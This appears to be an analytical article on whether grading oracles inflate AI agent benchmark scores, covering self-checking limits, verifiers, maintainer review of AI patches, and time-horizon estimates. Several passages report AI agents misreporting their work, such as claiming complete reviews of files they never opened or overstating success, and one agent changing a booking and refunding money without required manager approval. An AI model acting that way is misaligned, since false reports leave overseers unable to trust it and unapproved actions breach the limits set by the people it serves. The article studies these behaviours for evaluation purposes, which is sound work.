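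Agents could also test their methods without the oracle. The galaxy task included 126,907 other galaxies with known redshifts, so an agent could have set some aside for testing. Few runs did anything like this. About three quarters of the runs without the oracle checked only the format of their answer, and telling agents not to submit until they had convincing evidence barely changed that. With the oracle, the share of runs that checked their answers against reference data roughly tripled. Some of the gain may therefore have come from getting agents to check at all, which a weaker tool might also do.

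### Choosing among finished attempts

An oracle can also raise an agent's score after the work is done, by picking the best of several attempts. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, measured how much this could raise scores on AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from four machine learning papers. They removed a function from a paper's code and all numerical results from its text. The agent had to rewrite the function, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the true ones.

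GPT-4o succeeded on 35.3% of the 85 tasks with one attempt and on 48.2% when the best of five attempts counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31.8% to 42.2%. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts would have taken GPT-4o to 89%. The difference between a model's one-attempt and best-of-five scores is the most an oracle could add by choosing among those five attempts. An oracle the agent could consult while working might add more, because a verdict of failure could lead the agent to try something new. When each model chose among its own attempts, it scored somewhat higher than with one attempt but well below the best of five.

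The agents could run the code during the task, and this partial check may have raised their scores more than an oracle would. When Kim and colleagues made GPT-4o follow a fixed sequence of steps, with no chance to debug, its success rate fell from 35.3% to 8.3%. That drop is about twice the gain from choosing the best of five, although the fixed sequence also restricted the agent in other ways. The reasoning model o3-mini fell much less, from 33.3% to 27.8%.

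On MLE-bench, agents usually choose their final submission by its score on a validation set. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing by the true test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The validation score is less reliable because the agent may have overfitted to it, or a bug may have inflated it.

Better partial checks can close much of a gap like this without giving agents the final verdict. In *AIChipBench* (2026), agents design chips that speed up AI calculations. When agents could see only checks on a design's output, the final grader accepted 144 of 384 attempts. Coarse information about the design's internal state raised this to 208, and full information raised it to 295. Of the submissions that passed every check the agent could see, the grader rejected 34% with output checks alone but only 6% with full information.

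### The effects side by side

The next table gives the oracle's advantage in percentage points. The middle column compares the oracle score with the score from a single answer. The last column compares it with the agent's score when the agent could keep working, or choose among its attempts, without the oracle. For Wiedmann and colleagues, a point is one hundredth of the gap.

| Experiment | Gain over one answer | Gain over working without the oracle |
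|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues: HotPotQA, GPT-4 | 12 | – |
| Huang and colleagues: grade-school math, GPT-4 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Huang and colleagues: CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 47.9 |
| Stechly and colleagues: graph coloring, GPT-4 | 22 | 36 |
| Stechly and colleagues: Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 20 | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues: AutoExperiment, GPT-4o | 12.9 | Less than 12.9 |
| *AIRA_2*, citing earlier work: MLE-bench | – | 9 to 13 |
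| McFadyen and colleagues: HLE | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| McFadyen and colleagues: SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| McFadyen and colleagues: command-line tasks | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| McFadyen and colleagues: medical questions | 15.7 | 3.0 |
| McFadyen and colleagues: mathematics | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues: three science tasks, Qwen-122B | – | 10.1 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues: three science tasks, Step-3.7-Flash | – | 2.4 |

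The largest numbers in the last column come from older models that replaced right answers with wrong ones. For the models of 2025 and 2026, the column ranges from about 2 to 16 points, far below the 69 points in the earlier example of ten independent attempts. Several of these figures are probably too low, because McFadyen and colleagues credited any right submission and Wiedmann and colleagues' measure compresses the galaxy results. Still, they do little to show that recent agents owe most of their scores to an oracle, at least in coding, where agents can run programs and read the errors. HLE is the exception. A rough calculation from the reported gains suggests that about half of the oracle score there came after the first answer.

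Removing the oracle can also change how models rank. *OWE-Bench* reports that scoring agents on separate cases from those they develop on changes the order of models when an agent has fitted its work to the development cases. In Wiedmann and colleagues' results, Qwen scored higher than Step with the oracle (0.923 to 0.889) but lower without it (0.822 to 0.865). An evaluator therefore can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

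## Whether agents can check their own work instead

Agents that check their own work approve some wrong answers, and each retry gives them another chance to do so. If an agent could judge its answers as well as an oracle does, it would keep trying until it approved one, and that answer would be right. Losing the oracle would then add only the time the agent spends judging.

### The ceiling set by false acceptance

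Suppose each attempt is right with probability q, and the agent's check passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt is then right and passes with probability q, or is wrong and passes with probability (1 − q)f. Otherwise it fails the check and the agent tries again with the same chances. Failed attempts take time, but they don't change the mix of right and wrong among the answers that pass. The first answer to pass is therefore right with probability

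q / (q + (1 − q)f)

This formula gives a ceiling because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. An agent limited to k attempts does somewhat worse, since it may run out before any answer passes. Its success rate is the formula's value multiplied by 1 − ((1 − q)(1 − f))^k, the chance that at least one answer passes.

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this gives 71%, as in the earlier example. If the agent is right only 2% of the time, the result falls to 17% with the same check.

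| Attempts allowed | q = 0.2, perfect check | q = 0.2, f = 0.1 | q = 0.02, perfect check | q = 0.02, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

With no limit on attempts, accepting wrong answers lowers the stronger agent's score by 29 points and the weaker agent's by 83. Nearly all of the weaker agent's attempts are wrong, so a check that rejects nine in ten wrong answers still accepts about five wrong answers for every right one.

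A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, where f is the fraction of wrong answers that pass. If the check passes only a fraction a of right answers, the multiplier is a/f. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that mathematics checkers often recognize only some valid answers. For a 90% chance of ending with a right answer, the stronger agent needs a check that passes fewer than 3% of wrong answers, while the weaker one needs a check that passes about one in 440. Each agent's success rate also varies by task, so its check helps least on the tasks where it is most often wrong.

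### Retrying against weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released in 2024 as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and 50 to each MBPP problem. They checked the solutions with the benchmarks' original tests, then used much larger test suites to determine which were correct. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

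Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases a weaker model couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why retries soon add more wrong solutions than right ones. The model had an 87% success rate on the easy 58% of tasks and a 13% rate on the rest, and the tests caught three quarters of its wrong solutions. Retrying until a solution passes can therefore reach at most 96% accuracy on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. The first attempt gives a right solution that passes the tests for 56% of tasks and a wrong one that passes for 11%. A second attempt at the tasks that failed adds about 8 percentage points of right solutions and 6 of wrong ones. A third adds 3 points of right solutions and 4 of wrong ones, because almost all the remaining tasks are hard.

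If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, this model should stop after two attempts. In the paper's experiments, when a wrong solution did four times as much harm, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. For some model families, though, false acceptances rose much more slowly with retries, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

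*Sample, Mix, or Verify* later measured how much more convincing stronger models' mistakes are. The HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the stronger model makes far fewer mistakes. For illustration, the ceiling is 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time if 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass, and 97% for a model that is right 90% of the time even if 31% of its wrong solutions pass.

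Better tests raise the ceiling even if the model stays the same. In the 2024 experiments, the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the solutions that passed the tests were wrong. But people wrote these tests, and an agent working alone usually has to supply its own.

### Learned verifiers and model judges

Without good tests, an agent can ask a language model to judge its answers or use a learned verifier, a model trained to score them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* compares several such checks on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, eight language-model judges passed an average of 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so a pass less than doubled the odds that an answer was right.

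Adding judges didn't help there, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one raised success by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

Weaver, a learned verifier that combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, picked correct answers to 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it picked correct answers to about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. A verifier that works well in one subject may therefore do worse than a simple judge in another, and the only way to find out is to test it on answers already known to be right or wrong.

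A verifier also needs alternatives to choose from. When an agent had one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, adding a model that read the proposed repairs and rejected doubtful ones lowered the agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The model rejected some correct repairs and had no others to replace them. Filtering became worthwhile when the agent had several attempts.

*UniScale* (2026) reports a verifier that scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one about 81% of the time, based on 105,840 samples. Some of that may come from recognizing easy questions, since the samples cover 210 questions of varying difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* found a small effect of this kind in the SWE-bench repairs, where the same measure fell from 79% across all issues to 75% when comparing only repairs for the same issue.

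Models can also judge answers better if they use more computation to do it. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi found in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that comparing several answers to the same question helps a model locate errors, because disagreements between the answers show where errors may be. Frontier models verified answers accurately this way, but were remarkably weak at it without such help.

### Coding agents as reviewers

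Recent coding agents are also poor judges of finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took 109 wrong programs that each of ten agents had submitted as complete. They paired each program with a correct one the same agent had written for the same request. Each of the ten models behind the agents then reviewed all 2,180 programs with authorship hidden.

The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven lenient models, including all four of Anthropic's, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. OpenAI's three models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The reviewers' own tests passed the right program and failed the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

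Each reviewer's acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for right programs than for wrong ones. By the formula above, the best reviewer consistent with these figures could raise an agent's success rate from 20% to at most about 28%.

The task was harder than ordinary reviewing because the agents that wrote the wrong programs had already had a chance to test them, so the obvious failures were mostly gone. Some verdicts may also have been unfair to the reviewers, because the specifications were written by language models from hidden tests and have not been reviewed by a person. Cuadron and Gupta did have models from three families audit every specification, and two models could solve 78% of them without seeing the tests. Salesforce reports a similar weakness on its own benchmark, VIBEPASS, where models that almost always write correct code have trouble finding faults in code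 that looks nearly right.

Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment shows how unnoticed mistakes affect longer work. The agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from earlier ones. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agents never saw the results. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. The drop is smaller than it would be if the requests were independent, since an agent with a 95% chance of completing each one would then complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

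A better comparison gives agents the same request with different starting code. Their failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on code that contained an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' own code. On agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well as on human code. The extra failures therefore came mainly from the lack of a pass/fail result on the earlier code, and much less from the quality of the agents' code.

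In another version of the experiment, agents learned after each failed request only that verification had failed, and they could then make one repair. This raised the average chain completion rate from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Restarting on the same code without being told of the failure didn't help, so the improvement came from the verdict itself.

Even with the message, more than half of the mistakes remained after the repair. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 received up to eight rejections in a row, they fixed 54% to 59% of their mistakes. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rejections that didn't name them. An agent without an oracle often also can't find its mistake, and a pass/fail oracle indicates only whether the work passed.

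Newer models may need the verdict less because they make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, completed 39% of the chains, and Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, completed 67%. Opus 5.5 also repaired 30% of newly broken tests at the next request without any message, the highest share of the ten models. It was still among the lenient reviewers, so its improvement seems to have come mostly from writing better code rather than from judging it better.

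### Reports of work that agents didn't do

Agents also often misreport what they have done, though this should be easier than judging whether the result is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which gives agents a collection of files to review and then compares their reports with the record of their actions. The five jobs include auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. In every job, all the files fit in the model's context window, so no agent had to leave any out.

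Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent received even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, the 12 agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The agent said it had reviewed everything in just over half of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in more than a quarter, and admitted it in only a fifth. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and reports from more capable models in the same family were no more honest.

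Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

Delegating to subagents improved the agents' work but not their reports. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, they more often opened every file. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models.

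These agents had a record of which files they had opened, which was all they needed to report accurately. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful and give lower ratings to honest admissions of partial work, but they didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an agent that doesn't keep track of what it has done is poorly placed to judge whether its work is correct.

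The rates on OverclaimBench are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the jobs mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This doesn't conflict with OverclaimBench's rates, because the 2% covers only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the job.

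Ordinary overstatements also take up users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined false reports that agents in real sessions later admitted to. Most often, the agent had overstated its success. Users needed another 4.3 messages and nearly 13 minutes on average to deal with a false report. A detector for such reports, based on patterns in these sessions, scored about 13 percentage points higher than the baseline on a standard measure of accuracy.

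### When the evidence is out of reach

An agent's files and log sometimes don't contain the information needed to tell whether it succeeded. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise its work on an open-ended task. Simulated users, whom the agent couldn't reach, determined how well each version actually did. The experiment varied whether the agent, a separate AI judge, or the simulated users decided which changes to keep.

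The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. When the agent decided which changes to keep, it accepted every one, and the work ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. The judge read the whole work, the latest change and its own past verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted made the work worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

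Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where anyone could verify success by reading the work, and its false acceptances disappeared. This suggests that the judge struggled on the open-ended task because it lacked information. A more capable judge with the same access might not do much better, because the text doesn't determine how users will respond. The study is a small pilot with one agent, so the percentages could change a lot in a larger one.

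The users' verdicts were useful even without measurements. The average result was 110.0 when the agent learned only whether its change had passed, and 113.0 when it also saw the measurements. Bertran and colleagues similarly found that one bit of feedback per submission was enough for agents developing machine learning models.

Other evidence is available to the agent, but the agent doesn't look at it or doesn't apply the right standard. ThinkingBox, a benchmark that Microsoft introduced in October 2026, gives agents customer-service jobs and grades the records they leave behind instead of what they tell the customer. In one case, a traveler asked for a quiet room. The agent said it had added the request, but the booking's special-requests field was still empty. Rereading the booking would have exposed the mistake.

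In another ThinkingBox task, a traveler wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's prior approval. Microsoft reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. A check that only compared the agent's message with the booking would have passed these attempts, because the message was true. The agent also needed to check the change against the policy.

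Agents could check their own work more than they now do, but when Wiedmann and colleagues told agents to gather convincing evidence before submitting, their behavior barely changed.

### When the benchmark's oracle is wrong

An agent's judgement looks bad in these experiments because it disagrees with a grader, but graders make mistakes too. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer, and the grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. To build the correct database, the grader resets the agent's database, carries out a reference solution in it and leaves the result there.

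The benchmark's own score is unaffected, because the benchmark captures the agent's database before the reset. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case in which separate evaluation software graded each run again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, which the software graded as the agent's work. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed this database check. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed, so the faulty check had accepted at least 91% of the runs whose databases were wrong. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

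Chen also planted faults in graders to see whether a set of automatic checks would catch them. The checks caught 56 of the 63 faults, but none detected a grader that was too lenient about numbers. An agent that could consult such a grader would stop at the first wrong number the grader accepted.

A grader can also work as intended and still test too little. The computer scientist Ion Stoica has given the example of a key-value store (a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request) that passed its tests without storing any data. Such a program would pass a test that checks only whether each save reports success. A better test would save a value and read it back after a restart.

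Graders can err in the other direction by testing for something that the task never mentions. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark, included a test that relied on a name or file path the agent could not infer. Parts of the software with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. The ranking of the agents hardly changed when Ding removed the affected tests.

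Hidden requirements can make an oracle look more valuable than it is. An agent that sees the verdict learns that something is missing and can try other names, while an agent without it may fail even though its program does everything the task asked. Some of the gap between an oracle score and a self-checked score may therefore come from the benchmark, and readers can't tell how much unless its maintainers say what the tests assume. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish these hidden requirements, its audit results, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

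## Whether scores on checkable tasks predict work without a checker

A benchmark with a perfect grader and no oracle could still mislead an employer, because real work differs from checkable tasks in several ways. The agent may have nothing to check its answer against. The people who receive the work may want things that no test measures, such as readable code. The job may also be messier, with an unclear goal or background that only colleagues know. Results at work fall short of benchmark scores, often by a lot, but hiding the verdict from the agent during a test corrects only for the missing oracle.

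The easiest cases to interpret are those where the agent's work stays the same and only the judge changes.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent did not see the tests that came with the human solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions to decide whether a project could merge (adopt) them without substantial further work. None was usable as submitted, although four had passed every test.

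All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring these four up to standard, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken on an average issue. With a sample this small, all four would fail about 6% of the time even if half of all test-passing code were usable.

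A missing oracle can't explain why the agent's success rate fell from 38% to zero when a person reviewed the code, because both standards were applied to the same code and the agent saw no verdict under either. The issues also don't seem to have been unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 43% on benchmark tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% it achieved on these real issues before human review.

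In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest as reviewers. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in these projects, which all supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

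Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The average model scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, or 35 points lower without the correction.

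Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, which means the tests had accepted a wrong answer. Other rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the maintainers were applying a stricter standard than the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passes failed review on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker at it than Anthropic's models.

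Each agent in this study also had only one submission, whereas a human developer can revise a patch in response to a maintainer's comments and submit it again. The maintainer is a kind of oracle, though a slow and labor-intensive one, whose feedback the agents didn't get. For this reason, METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

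It is hard to say how much a second submission would have helped. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their code had failed, the agents repaired fewer than half of their mistakes. Maintainers usually say what is wrong, and a comment like "follow the project's naming rules" is easier to act on than "failed". But each round would also take up the time of a maintainer, whose work the agent is supposed to reduce, so a score earned that way would measure usefulness more than autonomy.

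There is weak evidence that the gap was growing. The models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The study includes no model newer than September 2025, and a developer can probably change a model's habits of documentation and style in one round of training.

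### Freelance projects and human judges

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People, not an automatic grader, judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%.

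The sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is the best evidence against the view that AI is improving only where a program can check the answer. Much of what models learned in that period, whether from checkable tasks or other training, carried over to work that people judge by looking at it.

The scores themselves were low, and even the best agent fell short on most projects. No version of these projects has an automatic grader, so we can't tell how many failures came from a lack of feedback, a messy brief or a high standard. The standard must account for some of them, because work slightly worse than a professional's counts as a failure even if a client would have accepted it at a tenth of the price. On the other hand, the index doesn't test whether agents can choose what is worth doing, because a client had already decided what to commission.

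### Tasks of judgement in METR's update

The longest checkable tasks that agents complete now take people more than a day. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the coding and optimization tasks.

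How well the 27-hour figure describes unsupervised work depends on whether the agents could check their scores before submitting. If they could run the scoring function, as on RE-Bench, the figure partly reflects their access to an oracle. If they had to submit without feedback, it already reflects their own judgement about when they were done. Tasks with checkable answers can use either rule, so reports of the figure should state which rule each task used.

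Newsroom America reports that on the update's open-ended tasks, models produced no useful evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

Those findings are more compatible than they may seem. A count of useful designs can stay at zero for a long time while the designs improve, because nearly useful designs and hopeless ones both count as failures. A rating of how much work each design still needed, like the estimates of repair time in METR's August study, would show progress sooner.

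The models' philosophy result is more likely due to weaker ability at the task, perhaps because their training covered it less, than to a missing oracle. People who score an argument presumably get no verdict while they read it either, and they still did better than the models. The evaluation design result is harder to interpret because a person designing an evaluation can try it on colleagues and drop what doesn't work, and an agent that could do the same would have a partial check. Nobody has compared either task with and without feedback, so the update can show that judgement lags behind coding but not how much an oracle would close the gap.

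### Delegated tasks inside OpenAI

The evidence closest to ordinary work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of jobs that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for jobs that would take a person two to four hours. For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

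Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. Real jobs have no answer key to check success against, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands are based on estimated human effort. An earlier edition of the report, from September, used internal logs and records of how OpenAI allocated its processors, according to *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum.

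Judging success from records of use can introduce two errors that benchmarks don't have, though benchmarks have other faults. A job may look like a success because nobody noticed the agent's mistake, and the high rate of false acceptance among AI reviewers suggests that this could happen often. If a researcher steps in because they have changed their mind about what they want, the job may look like a failure.

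The Rundown AI notes that the mix of jobs also changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate. Researchers who learn which jobs agents handle well will send them more of those, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

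METR's success curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons if we assume that every job's length is the geometric middle of its band, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours. On the curve, the odds of success equal (h/t)^b, where t is the job's length, h is the length at which success is 50% likely, and b is the slope. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in the shorter band and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, in the longer one. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, so b is log₂ 1.58, or about 0.66. This gives a time horizon of about 2.2 hours for October. The same steps give the March figures.

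| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on jobs of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on jobs of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a 3.9-fold increase. Growth at work was slower than on the benchmark but of a similar order, which gives some support for using benchmark trends to anticipate trends at work. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but this result is less reliable because it comes from extending a line through two points far beyond either of them. If it is right, a persistent share of jobs failed for reasons other than their length.

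Success also varied by type of work. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low rate for serving code is hard to explain by missing feedback, because an engineer can run, test and time the code, which ought to make it easier to check than most research work. The serving jobs may have been much longer, or their worst faults may appear only under the load of real users.

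OpenAI interviewed some of its own researchers, who also criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

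In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on jobs of four to eight hours, because a system that can sometimes finish a job of several days with direction may usually fail at a shorter one without it. But a reader who hears only the September claim will probably imagine a more dependable system than the October figures indicate.

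### Naam's ratios

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark scores with company data. It starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Naam uses METR's data to convert this score into an expected time horizon at 80% success, then divides that by the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the company. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, whose figures come from the documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, give ratios of 111 and 114.

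The models behind the 33 and 41 figures are comparable. For the best model from any company on September 1, 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is not far from the 16 minutes in the table above, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable.

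Like the critics of METR's measure, Naam attributes the gap to task selection, because tasks that a program can grade are more clearly defined than real work, even within computer science. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Naam therefore argues for relying on data from real use from now on and pressing every AI company to publish it.

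Naam records three objections, and one of them, that ECI may not be the ideal measure, has some merit. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion for 80% success in September, while METR reported up to 27 hours at 50% success for public models in November. METR's two fits for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope between 0.6 and 1, at which a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, or 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still large, but much of the 133-fold difference seems to come from the conversion rather than from METR's measurements.

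Another objection is that some tasks people give agents may be impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a speed that the hardware can't reach. METR repairs broken tasks in its suite, but nobody does that for requests at work. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten horizons measured at high success rates. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That raises the odds of success it needs on those tasks from 4 to 16, which cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter if the slope is 1 and to a tenth if the slope is 0.6. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent has an 80% horizon.

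This would also explain why the 80% horizon stayed flat while the 50% horizon grew. It wouldn't make Naam's figures wrong, because real work includes impossible requests and a good colleague points them out. But a person would also fail to complete them. Nobody has published an 80% horizon for OpenAI's researchers on the same jobs, but the people who supplied the task times for METR's suite had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, for reasons that had little to do with their ability.

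The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that publish such data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's measure of unaided success. Claude also produced some of the ratings.

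The public part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The estimate concerns checkable tasks, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents do better than OpenAI's on messy work. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers.

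### Why the ratio is not the size of the oracle effect

The two horizons differ in their tasks, their standards of success and the clocks that measure task length, as well as in access to an oracle. Naam's 33 therefore can't be read as the factor by which oracles inflate a time horizon.

METR's choice of whom to time could by itself account for a fair part of the ratio. METR times people who are new to a task, such as a contractor who has never seen the code, so a horizon of eight hours means eight hours for a newcomer. METR warns that this probably overestimates how long an expert would need in their own job. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code well, the same job would be counted as shorter. If a newcomer takes three times as long as those researchers, for example, using the same baseline for both would lower the ratio from 33 to 11 without any difference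 in what the agent can do.

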